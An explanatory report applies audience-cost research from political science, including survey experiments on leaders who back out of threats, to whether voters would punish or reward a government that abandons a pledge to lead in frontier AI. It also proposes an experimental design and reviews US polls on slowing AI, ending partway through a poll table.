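# Public support for AI regulation and slowdown: would voters punish or reward a leader who steps back?

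## What audience costs are, and what a reverse audience cost would be

Public support for regulating or slowing artificial intelligence (AI) bears on the older question in political science of what happens at home to a leader who makes a public commitment and then drops it. Several governments have said publicly that they intend to build, host or lead in the most capable AI systems, which this report calls a frontier ambition. If voters punish leaders for broken promises, such a government would be hurt politically by restraint, meaning any decision to slow, pause, cap or strictly regulate frontier AI development, alone or by agreement. Yet pollsters in many countries find majorities for strict rules and even for pauses. Voters might therefore not punish a leader who steps back, or they might instead punish leaders who keep pursuing frontier AI.

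An audience cost is the domestic political damage a leader suffers for making a public commitment and then not keeping it. The leader may lose a few points of approval or lose office. With a reverse audience cost, the leader gains support by abandoning the commitment or loses support by keeping it. Both ideas come from research on threats of war, and applying them to a promise about technology takes some work.

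### Fearon's argument

When two governments are in a dispute, each knows how willing it is to fight but not how willing the other is. Both would gain by exaggerating, so plain assurances carry little information. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that a leader can make a threat more credible by making it in public, because voters and political opponents will punish a retreat. That gives a leader who doesn't intend to fight a reason not to make the threat, and it gives the foreign government a reason to believe a leader who does make it. Fearon inferred that democracies, which have stronger domestic audiences, should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than autocracies.

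His model, which Özyurt (2014) restates in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, is a war of attrition. At every moment each state can escalate, quit or attack. An attack by either side leaves each state with a loss of *w*. A state that quits at time *t* gives up the prize and also pays *c* × *t*, where *c* is the speed at which its audience cost builds. Quitting is better than fighting only until *t* = *w*/*c*. If war would cost 12 and a state's audience cost grows by 3 a month, it reaches that point after four months; a rival whose cost grows by 2 a month reaches it after six. When both governments know these numbers, the rival gives up at once, because it can see that the other side will pass the point of no return first. When they don't know them, both may pass that point and go to war over something neither thought worth a war. Özyurt adds that the government with the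 faster-growing audience cost can lose this advantage and do worse if the prize is small relative to the cost of attacking, or if each side already suspects that the other will never back down.

*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011), which criticizes the theory, quotes Fearon's paper separating two losses. One is the loss from conceding the thing in dispute, which is the same whenever a leader concedes. The other is the extra loss created by the public confrontation, which includes audience costs. A country that slows its AI industry might lose markets or military advantage, and voters might blame the leader for that even if nobody had ever promised anything, so the audience cost is only the blame that a promise adds.

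### From a threat of war to a pledge to lead

A pledge to lead in AI could work through the same steps. A prime minister announces that the country will host the most capable systems, and companies and officials plan around the announcement. If the prime minister later decides to pause, the opposition can accuse them of breaking a promise. A rival government that foresees this accusation will doubt that the country could ever slow down. That doubt helps a government that wants to look determined, but it is a problem if the government wants to negotiate a mutual halt.

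Fearon's later paper, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), extends the logic beyond crises to commitments in grand strategy. It distinguishes tying hands, which creates a penalty that applies only if the leader fails to follow through, from sinking costs, which means spending money up front, as when a state mobilises troops. A speech promising AI leadership is an example of tying hands. Public money already spent on data centres is a sunk cost. It is gone whatever the leader does next, and its value as a signal does not depend on an audience.

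The analogy is loose in several places. A threat of war usually refers to some act by an opponent, and it eventually becomes clear whether the leader has carried it out. A pledge to lead in AI has no deadline and no single moment of retreat. A government can tighten licensing, let a subsidy lapse and sign an agreement on testing while still calling itself a leader. Snyder and Borghard argue that vague threats leave the public unable to hold a leader to them. The leader can claim that the opponent's act was not the kind the threat covered, that a concession elsewhere removed the need to act, or that some minor measure carried out the threat. A leader who steps back on AI could similarly claim that the pause covers only the most dangerous systems, that the rival has slowed too, or that leadership now means safety. If the audience cost of an AI retreat turned out to be small, the reason could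 simply be that nobody could say when the promise was broken.

Carrying on is also less visible for a leader who has promised AI leadership than for one who has threatened war. Everyone notices a war, but another year of pursuing AI leadership looks much like the last unless something goes wrong.

Then there is time. Fearon's confrontation is a continuous contest, but an AI pledge may stand for years while the facts beneath it change. Park (2019), in *Domestic Politics and International Bargaining*, faults most earlier work for running together the decision to commit and the later decision to follow through, as though nothing could happen in between. A leader who promised a race in one year and called it off three years later could point, perhaps truthfully, to what engineers had learned meanwhile. (The logic applies in the other direction as well. A leader who promises a pause and then resumes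 has also broken a public commitment.)

### Three levels of approval

Let A be the approval of a leader who never made the pledge, B the approval of a leader who pledged and carried on, and C the approval of a leader who pledged and withdrew.

The usual measure of an audience cost is A minus C. Michael Tomz set the pattern in 2007 with a survey experiment that randomly assigned respondents different scenarios. Some judged a leader who stayed out of a crisis (A), and others judged a leader who escalated and then backed down (C). The gap between the two helps show whether making the promise was wise, but it is little help to a leader who has already made one and must choose between following through (B) and backing down (C). Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, observe that scholars often treat the two comparisons as interchangeable, and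 they classify Fearon's original game as a comparison of B and C. An earlier experiment by Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, partly made that comparison too. It estimated the political penalty for backing down relative to every other option in a crisis, including fighting. They concluded that the penalty can grow so large that a president would in some circumstances prefer a war he will not win.

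The comparisons fit together by simple arithmetic:

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

Psychological research on audience costs, beginning with Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger, interprets the first bracket as a belligerence cost (support lost because the leader made the threat or entered the contest at all) and the second as an inconsistency cost (support lost because the leader said one thing and did another). For AI, the second bracket, B − C, is the sum of two reactions, because racing and pausing are different policies. A voter may prefer C to B because they like restraint, while still thinking less of the leader for the reversal.

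Suppose A is 50, B is 40 and C is 42. The usual measure gives an audience cost of eight points, but a leader now at 40 would gain two points by withdrawing.

The suggestion that voters would accept a retreat from the AI race can mean three things. The first is that they would not punish it, so C equals B. The second, stronger claim is that they would reward it, so C is above B, which is a reverse audience cost. The third is that racing loses support in the first place, so B is below A. This third claim is easily mistaken for evidence of a reward, but it doesn't show one, because voters who dislike the race may dislike a broken promise even more. In that case, the leader would lose support by entering the race and lose more by leaving it. The absence of punishment also gives a leader no electoral reason to withdraw, since support would stay the same.

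### An invented example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a leader who pledged to win the AI race now withdraws from it. Sixty per cent of voters want restraint, and on the policy alone their approval is 8 points higher than if the leader had carried on. Another 25% want the race, and their approval is 10 points lower. The remaining 15% do not care about the policy. The inconsistency then lowers approval in all three groups, by 5 points in the ordinary case and by 1 point if the leader has a reason that people accept.

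| Voters | Share | Policy alone | After deducting 5 | After deducting 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want restraint | 60% | +8 | +3 | +7 |
| Want the race | 25% | −10 | −15 | −11 |
| Indifferent | 15% | 0 | −5 | −1 |
| All voters | 100% | +2.3 | −2.7 | +1.3 |

With the full deduction, the leader loses 2.7 points even though the new policy has majority support of more than two to one. With the small deduction, the leader gains 1.3 points. The leader breaks even at a deduction of only 2.3 points. A poll that finds 60% support for restraint provides only the "share" column of the table.

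The result also depends on salience, meaning how much an issue weighs in a person's vote. If the 60% cared half as much, so that the policy moved them by 4 points instead of 8, the policy effect across all voters would be −0.1. The leader would then gain nothing overall from siding with the majority, even before subtracting the penalty for inconsistency.

A uniform deduction is a strong assumption, because people who wanted restraint all along may forgive a leader for adopting it late. In post-1945 crises, Snyder and Borghard found no case of a public with dovish views punishing a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where they found audience costs at all, the public had been hawkish beforehand. If the 60% in the table deduct nothing and the other 40% deduct 5, the net becomes +0.3. So whether the leader gains or loses overall may depend less on the size of the majority than on whether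 its members mind inconsistency in a leader who now shares their view.

### When citizens would punish, according to the formal models

Fearon assumed that voters punish a leader who backs down, rather than deriving it. In a passage that Ashworth and Ramsay quote, Kenneth Schultz used poker to ask why sensible voters would punish a leader whose bluff is called, since bluffing is sometimes the right play. Theorists have given different answers, not all of which favour the leader who follows through.

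In the model in Slantchev's *The Watchful Eye* (2004), citizens punish a leader when they learn that the leader did something they would not have wanted had they known what the leader knew. They do not punish honest mistakes. Citizens of a democracy cannot learn enough from politicians alone to make the threat of punishment credible, because an opposition that wants office has its own motives for what it says about the government. A free press can supply the missing information even when its reports are noisy or somewhat biased. Applied to AI, this means that the deduction in the example depends on evidence voters can check, since they cannot distinguish a pause based on secret test results from a loss of nerve.

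Ashworth and Ramsay ask what citizens ought to do. In their model, a leader with private information about the chances of victory can leave things alone or demand more from a foreign state. If the leader makes a demand, the foreign state either chooses war or proposes a division of the disputed good, which the leader can accept or reject by fighting. Citizens care about the outcome and place no value on consistency itself. They fix in advance the probability of keeping a leader who made no demand (A), one who made a demand and settled (C), and one who made a demand and fought (B). Ashworth and Ramsay solve for the probabilities that serve citizens best.

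A always ranks above C. If settling carried no penalty, leaders in a weak position would start crises to get a generous offer, and the foreign state would stop making generous offers. But the order of B and C depends on how destructive war would be. When war would do fairly little harm, it sometimes happens, and leaders may be too ready to fight because others suffer most of the harm, so citizens do best to reward settling over fighting. When war would be very destructive, the best scheme avoids it altogether, and penalising retreat strengthens the leader's bargaining position.

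In an example using their formulas, the home country starts with 40% of the good, war costs each side a tenth of the good's value, and the leader feels half of the home country's cost. Under one optimal scheme, the leader's probability of being kept is 0.90 after never starting, 0.70 after settling and 0.65 after fighting. If war instead costs each side four tenths of the good's value, the probabilities can be 0.90, 0.40 and 0.50. There is an audience cost in both cases by the usual measure, A − C, but in the low-cost case the committed leader is better off retreating.

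The model has limited application to AI. Backing down in the model means accepting an offer from the other side, so the closest AI equivalent is a negotiated slowdown in which the rival gives something up. A leader who pauses alone receives no offer. Ashworth and Ramsay also describe the incentives that would serve citizens best, which actual voters may never have thought about. The model still supports two fairly modest conclusions about AI, that punishing retreat is not always in voters' interest and that a penalty measured against never having entered does not settle the matter.

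Park's model is closer to how a voter might reason. The voter multiplies the value of backing down relative to following through (*α*) by the issue's salience (*s*), then weighs the result against a dislike of inconsistency (*k*). The voter punishes a leader who follows through if the expected value of *α* is above zero, and forgives one who backs down only if it is above *k*/*s*. Between those thresholds, backing down is the better policy, but not by enough to outweigh the inconsistency. The voter would then punish either choice, so a leader certain of blame may as well back down.

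The more salient the issue, the smaller the advantage a retreat needs to be worth forgiving, and if *s* doubles, the required advantage halves. Many earlier writers had supposed the opposite, that voters who care more about an issue would be quicker to punish a leader for backing down on it. Park also allows for complicated issues, where the voter sees *α* only imprecisely. The less precisely the voter sees it, the more the voter defers to the leader, whichever way the leader goes. AI policy is complicated, so on this reasoning leaders would have more room to retreat from a pledge about it than the classic theory allows.

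Park's electorate, however, consists of one median voter. In the invented example, the median voter belongs to the 60%, gains 8 points from the policy, deducts 5, and forgives the leader. Overall approval still falls, because the 60% become only 3 points more favourable, while the 25% who want the race become 15 points less favourable and the indifferent become 5 points less favourable. At the full deduction, withdrawal would break even only if salience rose by a factor of about 2.2 equally among all voters. If salience rose only among people who want the race, approval would fall further.

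### Why the historical record misleads

The average penalty in historical cases where leaders abandoned public commitments will understate the penalty for a typical retreat, because leaders choose which commitments to make and which to abandon. A leader who expects a severe penalty either avoids the promise or keeps it, so that penalty never appears in the record. The retreats that historians can observe are mostly the ones that leaders expected to survive. Even a long list of painless withdrawals from some technology would therefore be weak evidence that withdrawing from AI is painless.

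This selection problem makes it hard to interpret a lack of observed penalties. Snyder and Borghard examined post-1945 crises, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any sign of audience costs. They conclude that the costs are minor, partly because leaders nearly always leave themselves a loophole. But leaders might leave loopholes because they fear the penalty. The cases are stronger evidence against the idea that leaders regularly stake their careers on clear threats than against the idea that breaking a clear promise would do them serious political damage.

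One statistical remedy is to build leaders' foresight into the estimate. In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco modeled repeated crises in which countries anticipate the cost of backing down and decide accordingly. They fitted the model to monthly records of military disputes from 1993 to 2007 and estimated a separate audience cost for each country. In the model, raising a country's cost made it stand firm more often in 78% of the pairings they examined and made its opponent concede more often in 75%. They argue that a country may still back down despite a large cost if it expects the peace that follows to last, but not for a brief respite.

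They also found that a free press raises audience costs, as Slantchev's theory implies, and that having an established rival lowers them. Democracies with rivals had costs roughly like those of autocracies with legal procedures for removing the executive, such as China. The finding about rivals is a little surprising if one assumes that a rival makes every step back more shameful. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, and they cover whatever a country loses, from any source, by yielding first in a military dispute, so they don't measure approval.

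A survey experiment avoids the selection problem more directly, because the researcher, not the leader, decides who retreats. But the leader, the promise and the retreat are all hypothetical, and respondents think about them because someone has asked.

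## Experiments on leaders who go back on a public commitment

Most survey experiments on broken commitments follow one that Michael Tomz conducted in the United States in 2004 and described in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009). A nationally representative sample of 1,127 adults read online about a country that had sent its military to take over a neighbour. Half learned that the American president stayed out, and the other half learned that the president threatened to intervene and then did nothing. The invader conquered its neighbour in both versions, so the only difference was the empty threat. Tomz also randomly varied the invader's strength, motives and form of government, and the effect on American safety and the economy, so that the result would not depend on the details of one crisis.

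Among people who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis, compared with 33% of those who read that the president stayed out. The difference of 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22) is the usual measure of the audience cost. In other experiments, Tomz found that the audience cost was larger when the president escalated further before retreating, and that it varied with the interests and military power involved. None of the 1,127 people in the 2004 experiment read about a president who carried out the threat.

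### Backing out and backing in

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, tested the choices missing from Tomz's experiment. They reasoned that if voters dislike inconsistency itself, voters should punish a president who promises to stay out of a war and then joins it ("backing in") as well as one who drops a threat ("backing out"). Between June and August 2014, they recruited 2,226 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read a version of Tomz's invasion story with one of six endings.

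| What the president said | What the president did | New information | Approve | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | No | 51% | 369 |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | No | 41% | 372 |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | Yes | 51% | 370 |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | No | 29% | 372 |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | Yes | 65% | 378 |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | No | 53% | 365 |

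A president who backed out without giving a reason scored 22 points lower than one who stayed out all along (interval 16 to 30). A president who backed in without giving a reason scored 12 points lower than one who made a threat and carried it out (interval 4 to 19). The sample was much younger than the country, with 86% of respondents under 44 against 44% of American adults, and it had more men and more graduates. Levy and colleagues found similar results when they analysed respondents separately by gender or by education.

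Across the four endings without new information, approval averaged 17 points lower when the president's action contradicted the earlier statement, 5 points lower when the president had made a threat, and 7 points higher when the president used force. A president who backed out had both made a threat and contradicted it, which accounts for the 22-point gap (17 + 5). One who backed in had contradicted a promise but had not made a threat, which accounts for the 12-point gap (17 − 5). This breakdown assumes that the reactions add up, which can't be tested with only four numbers.

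A president who has already made the threat faces a different gap, the 24 points between following through (53%) and backing out (29%). On these figures, 17 of those points come from inconsistency and 7 from the policy, since respondents mildly preferred a president who used force. If the public preferred the retreat, the policy part would count in the president's favour, but it would have to exceed 17 points before an unexplained retreat gained the president anything.

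### A retreat with a reason

In the versions that ended with new information, the president learned that intervention was not in American interests, and military experts agreed that the country should stay out. Approval of the retreat rose from 29% to 65%. That was 14 points higher than approval of a president who had stayed out from the start (interval 7 to 21) and 12 points higher than approval of one who carried out the threat. A president in this position would have gained by abandoning the commitment, an effect called a reverse audience cost.

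The size of the reward is hard to interpret, however, because the groups had different information. People who read about a president who stayed out all along never learned that experts thought staying out was right. If they had known, they might have approved of that president more, and the 14-point advantage of threatening first could have shrunk or disappeared. The benefit of retreating rather than following through once the information had arrived may have been larger than the 12 points measured, because a president who sent troops against the advice of military experts would probably have scored below 53%.

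Levy and colleagues took the idea from an earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, which produced a weaker result. Approval was 39% for a president who retreated because of new information and 33% for one who never entered, a difference too small to be statistically significant. In both experiments a good reason removed most or all of the penalty, but only the later one gives clear evidence of a reward.

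The treatment also combined the president's discovery of new information with an endorsement by experts. Levy and colleagues separated the two in a follow-up survey and found that each reduced the penalty on its own, new intelligence slightly more than agreement among military experts. In both surveys, the story presented the information as fact, and nobody in it accused the president of inventing an excuse.

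Giving a reason helped less when a president backed in. It raised approval from 41% to 51%, about the same as for carrying out a threat. One explanation is that people had already assumed there was a reason. Levy and colleagues asked respondents who had read no explanation whether the president had probably received new information, and belief was 8 points higher for a president who unexpectedly went to war (backing in) than for one who unexpectedly held back (backing out).

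### The replication

*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a repeat of the experiment, run in July and August 2021. Backing out again reduced support, but respondents were no less supportive of a president who backed in, breaking a promise to stay out, than of one who behaved consistently. The preprint suggests either that the literature has overstated the importance of inconsistency or that its importance depends on the period and context.

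If people punish leaders for backing out but not for backing in, a general dislike of broken commitments can't fully explain the punishment. For example, if backing out still loses a leader 22 points and backing in loses none, the same arithmetic as before attributes 11 points to inconsistency and 11 to having made the threat at all. A leader deciding whether to abandon a commitment has already lost the 11 points for making the threat and can't recover them by following through, so only the 11 for inconsistency should affect the decision.

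If the asymmetry holds for AI, it would favour leaders who race. Backing in would mean promising a pause and later resuming development, and the 2021 result suggests that a leader who did this might lose no support. But that result is weak evidence about AI because it comes from one unreviewed replication about sending troops, and respondents in 2014 did punish leaders for backing in.

### Inconsistency, belligerence and incompetence

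In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) used an experiment to separate complaints about a leader's inconsistency from complaints about the leader's belligerence. They concluded that the traditional design may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency.

One way to isolate the belligerence cost is to compare a leader who never entered with one who entered and followed through. In the 2014 figures, the first gets 51% and the second 53%, which suggests no belligerence cost, although on average making a threat lost the leader 5 points and using force gained 7, so the two effects nearly cancelled. A comparison for AI could mislead in the same way. If approval were equal for a leader who never promised to race and one who promised and raced, voters might be indifferent to both the promise and the race, or they might dislike the promise and like the data centres that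 followed.

Nomikos and Sambanis proposed a third complaint, that the leader is incompetent. In *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), they question the evidence for the theory that voters punish empty threats in order to protect the nation's honour. Nomikos summarises their results in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019). They define competence as the ability to achieve the outcome that the audience prefers, or the one it expects given its existing beliefs. In one of their experiments, perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did.

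Nomikos and Sambanis argue that the standard scenario leaves too much for respondents to fill in. Respondents who read that the president backed down may wonder whether the president misjudged the enemy, while those who read that the president stayed out may assume there was a good reason. The two groups then judge different imagined presidents. To control for this, Nomikos and Sambanis told respondents whether the president's advisers in the Pentagon expected an intervention to succeed. When the advisers expected success, people approved less of a president who stayed out. This narrowed the approval gap between staying out and backing down, so the audience cost shrank even though the broken threat was the same.

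Another of their tests replaced the American president with the leader of a named foreign country. Americans still disapproved of empty threats, which would not be expected if their aim were to protect their own country's reputation. The audience cost was smaller for foreign leaders, almost entirely because Americans approved less of a foreign leader who stayed out than of a president who did.

This test is better evidence against the reputation theory than against the penalty itself, because an American president still loses approval even if the reason is that people dislike inconsistent politicians everywhere. The explanation matters for predicting when the penalty will disappear. If voters dislike inconsistency, a leader can expect a penalty even for giving up a policy that voters never wanted, but if they are judging competence, there may be no penalty in that case. On that basis, Nomikos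 predicts that voters would not punish a president for not carrying out threats against Iran, citing a poll in which only 12% of Americans supported a pre-emptive attack.

Levy and colleagues instead see their evidence as support for the view that consistency matters. They asked people about the president's competence, America's reputation, and whether other countries would believe future American promises. Backing out made respondents over 30 points more likely to call the president incompetent, while backing in added only 8 points. Yet both kinds of reversal made people over 30 points more likely to think that future promises would lack credibility. The pattern also fits the competence theory, because backing out reduced both approval and perceived competence more than backing in did. And since people answered these questions after judging the president, some answers may be justifications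 for that judgment.

The effect of new information suggests that people care more about competence than consistency. In 2014, respondents gave a president who retreated on expert advice more than twice the approval of one who retreated without explanation, though both had broken the commitment equally plainly. People who cared mostly about consistency should have treated the two more alike. But when Tomz's respondents explained their views, 72% said they disapproved because the president had said one thing and done another, according to Levy and colleagues. The figure was 61% excluding those who also thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. People may treat an unexplained reversal as a sign of poor judgement, and drop that inference if someone explains the reversal.

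### Who punishes

An average penalty can hide large differences between voters. In *A Dispositional Theory of Reputation Costs*, Brutger and Kertzer (2018) used survey experiments and automated text analysis to study what people mean when they worry about their country's reputation. Hawks, who are readier to use force abroad, worried that inconsistency would damage it. Doves were just as concerned about reputation but thought belligerence and intervention damaged it. Some voters can therefore see a retreat as restoring the country's reputation, while others see it as damaging. Nomikos adds that liberals care less about inconsistency than conservatives do, and that women systematically prefer more peaceful options in a crisis.

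A supporter of AI restraint may resemble a dove in this respect and see a pause as an improvement in how the country behaves. But foreign-policy hawks and supporters of an AI race are not the same people. Someone can favour both a large army and strict limits on AI, and it isn't obvious how that person would judge a leader who stopped racing.

In *Promises or Policies?* (2014), Stephen Chaudoin tested how Americans reacted to learning that a trade policy would break an international agreement. People with firm views on trade reacted little because they mostly judged the policy itself. The broken agreement mattered more to people without firm views. A South Korean experiment on alignment with the Quad, the security grouping of the United States, Japan, India and Australia, had a similar result. Opponents of alignment tolerated or even rewarded a leader who retracted it.

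If voters behave this way on AI, the leader in the previous section's invented example would gain about 1.6 points, because only the indifferent 15% would deduct 5 points for inconsistency. The same leader lost 2.7 points when every voter did so. But Chaudoin's result concerns people with firm preferences about trade, an old political issue. A person who tells a pollster that AI should slow down may hold that view quite loosely, and would then belong with the voters who notice the broken promise.

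### Whose reversal, and in whose interest

An experiment from the 2016 presidential transition suggests that strong partisans do not excuse a leader from their own side who backs down. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, described the leader who backed down as Donald Trump, Barack Obama or simply "The President". Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Trump. Both Trump and Obama could reduce these costs by saying that the retreat was in America's interest, and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him.

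That justification was much thinner than the one in the 2014 experiment. It included no discovery and no experts, only an appeal to the national interest that almost any leader could make. It reduced the penalty for backing down, whereas the fuller justification turned the penalty into a gain. The equal treatment across parties may also be specific to that time, since Trump had not yet governed when the experiment took place and respondents had no record of his reversals in office to defend or attack.

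In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks used scenarios in which an American president makes a conciliatory move towards a rival. They found a related domestic advantage for hawkish presidents over dovish ones. Voters had more confidence in conciliation when a hawk pursued it, and were more likely to see that hawk as a moderate. The advantage persisted whether the effort succeeded or failed.

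A hawk who makes peace is acting out of character, which isn't quite the same as breaking a promise. Still, the result suggests that a politician with a long record of promoting the AI industry could slow it down and lose less support than one whom voters already suspected of wanting a slowdown. The record would be evidence that the reason for slowing down was serious. This is in some tension with the inconsistency theory, which implies that the loudest advocate of a race should lose the most support for leaving it. Both effects could be real and partly offset each other.

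### What politicians and rivals expect

A leader decides before knowing how voters will react, so fear of a penalty can prevent a retreat that voters would have accepted. In the summer of 2006, Tomz and three students interviewed members of the British House of Commons. They gave 47 of them a version of the invasion story and asked whether most British voters would approve of the prime minister's behavior. Of the members who read about an empty threat, 59% expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read about a prime minister who stayed out without making a threat.

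Tomz asked voters for their own opinion but asked politicians to guess the majority's, so the 44-point gap and the 16-point American audience cost do not show that politicians overestimated the cost nearly threefold. A small change in opinion can make many observers change their guess about which side has a majority. The 44-point estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from 19 to 66 points, because one group had only 27 members and the other 20. The interviews do show that many politicians expect punishment for an unexplained retreat, though the members interviewed were more interested in foreign affairs than the House as a whole.

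Americans also expect foreign leaders to lose approval at home after making an empty threat. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, surveyed 1,404 Americans in October 2025 about a dispute over an American military base. Some read that a foreign leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and others read that the leader never made a threat. The share who expected the leader's own citizens to approve was 28.6 points lower in the first group. The gap was similar whether the foreign country was a democracy (27.1 points) or a dictatorship (30.0 points).

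The British politicians were divided on the same issue. When asked whether a democratic leader or a dictator was more likely to lose power after backing down, 46% chose the democrat, 32% chose the dictator and 22% saw no difference. Those who chose the dictator said that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong.

These expectations could make a mutual AI slowdown harder to negotiate. If each government assumes that the other would be in trouble at home for stepping back, each has reason to doubt the other's offer, even if both populations would welcome a deal. This is an extrapolation from how ordinary Americans judged an imaginary military dispute, and officials who study a rival for a living may judge that rival differently.

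### From military threats to AI pledges

None of these experiments concerns AI or a government that gives up a promise to lead in a technology. In several of them, people became more forgiving when they learned why a leader had changed course, and they seem to have forgiven more when the reason was better. These results seem the most likely to apply to AI. There is little experimental evidence that voters would reward a leader who abandoned an AI pledge without explanation.

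A leader who goes back on an AI commitment may find it difficult to give the kind of reason that worked best. In the story, military experts agreed with the president and nobody contradicted them. With AI, other experts and the opposition could dispute the evidence. The experiments provide little evidence about how the 65% approval would change if someone else argued that the information was wrong.

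The size of the penalty is even less certain to carry over. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may have punished backing out more heavily because the president had threatened to send troops on a specific condition, that the attack continued. The attack did continue, so the broken commitment was obvious. The promise to stay out had no such condition, and people could read it as applying only for the time being. A promise to be a world leader in AI is also open-ended, so pointing out the reversal in a scenario could create a penalty that real voters would not impose.

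Trager and Vavreck found that, before fighting starts, the president also has some control over the size of the penalty. A leader might raise the penalty for retreating from an AI target by attaching a date, a budget and their own name to it.

In Tomz's scenario, people judge the president's competence after the invader has already won. After an AI pause, nobody would know for months or years whether the country had avoided a disaster or given its rival a lead. If an experiment asked people to judge the leader on the day of the announcement, later events could reverse their judgment in either direction.

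In most of the scenarios above, the president gets nothing for backing down. Trager and Vavreck also measured approval when the foreign state conceded, and found it higher than for any other outcome of the crisis. If a rival also agrees to stop, voters may think a leader who halts an AI programme has won a concession rather than retreated. If an experiment left the rival's conduct unstated, some respondents could assume that both sides had agreed to stop, and others that their own leader had given in for nothing.

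### A direct test

A direct test would start with three versions of a leader. In version A, the leader never promises to lead in AI, and the country restricts the most capable systems. In version B, the leader promises to lead and keeps pursuing that goal. In version C, the leader makes the same promise but later adopts the restrictions in A. The promise should be specific, for example that the country will host the world's most capable system within four years, so that respondents can tell whether the leader has kept it.

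Each version would also vary in two ways. In half of the scenarios, the main rival would stop too, under an agreement that inspectors can check, and in the other half it would continue. Half of the respondents would also learn that government tests had found the newest systems unsafe and that independent experts agreed. In the third version, the leader would cite these findings as the reason for stopping, or give no reason if the findings were left out. The findings should also appear in the versions about the other two leaders, to avoid the weakness in the 2014 experiment, where only people who read about a reversal received the information.

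Three leaders, two kinds of rival and two states of evidence make twelve groups.

| | Rival continues, no findings | Rival continues, tests find danger | Rival stops, no findings | Rival stops, tests find danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no promise, restricts AI | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| B: promises to lead, carries on | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| C: promises to lead, restricts AI | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

Comparing B and C in each column would show whether a leader who had made the promise gained by keeping it. The second column is the hardest case for a leader with a good reason, because the country stops for safety while its rival continues. If C did better than B only in the columns where the rival stops, the public would be rewarding an agreement and would offer little protection to a leader who paused alone.

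A fourth leader, who makes no promise but races anyway, would separate reactions to the policy from reactions to the broken promise. This leader's approval minus A's gives the value respondents place on racing. Subtracting that value from B's lead over C leaves the penalty for inconsistency, provided that the two effects are additive. Suppose approval is 50% for A, 44% for the leader who races without a promise, 42% for B and 40% for C. Racing is then worth −6 points, B leads C by 2, and the inconsistency penalty is 2 − (−6) = 8 points. Without the fourth leader, the 2-point gap would look like near-indifference rather than two sizeable reactions that nearly cancel.

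Such a survey would need roughly 4,700 people, in twelve groups of about 390. With approval near 50%, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups at the usual significance level. By pooling the four columns, researchers could detect an overall difference of 5 points between B and C. They could also detect a 10-point change in that gap due to the rival's decision, but probably not a 5-point change. Groups of about 370, as in the 2014 experiment, would detect a true 5-point difference only a little over a quarter of the time, so finding no penalty in a study that size would be weak evidence that none exists.

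The researchers should ask respondents for their views on AI, and how much those views affect their vote, some weeks before showing them a scenario. Chaudoin's result suggests dividing respondents by how firm their preferences are, and Brutger and Kertzer's suggests measuring hawkishness separately. A random half could also read an opposition statement calling the restrictions a surrender, and everyone could answer again a month later. If respondents still rewarded a well-explained pause a month later, even after reading the opposition statement, a leader would have better grounds for relying on that reward than any of the existing experiments provide.

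## American polls on AI rules, pace and pauses

In the invented example of a leader who withdrew from the AI race, 60% of voters wanted restraint. American pollsters have measured the real share many times, asking about the pace of AI, regulation, pauses and bans. The questions below include no downside to restraint, such as slower progress or a rival moving ahead, so the answers show what people want when restraint seems to have no drawbacks.

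Most surveys find that a little under two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports 64% in a September survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63%, and YouGov (2026) found 65% around the start of June. An earlier YouGov poll found 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports the lowest figure, half of registered voters.

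Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of adults think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65% said in February and March that the government had done too little, and 68% said so in June and July.

Support for a pause is about as high. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports 67% support, from a survey the commercial firm funded itself. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, puts support for an immediate pause at just under two-thirds. In a poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress, 68% of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Common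 Dreams, a progressive news site. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a later Bryson Gillette survey in which 58% of registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

| Pollster, with outside sponsor where named | Fieldwork | Sample | Question (abridged) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 Feb 2026 | 5,119 adults | Pace of AI's advance? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
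| YouGov, for the Economist | May 2026 | Adults | Pace of AI development? | 71% too fast |
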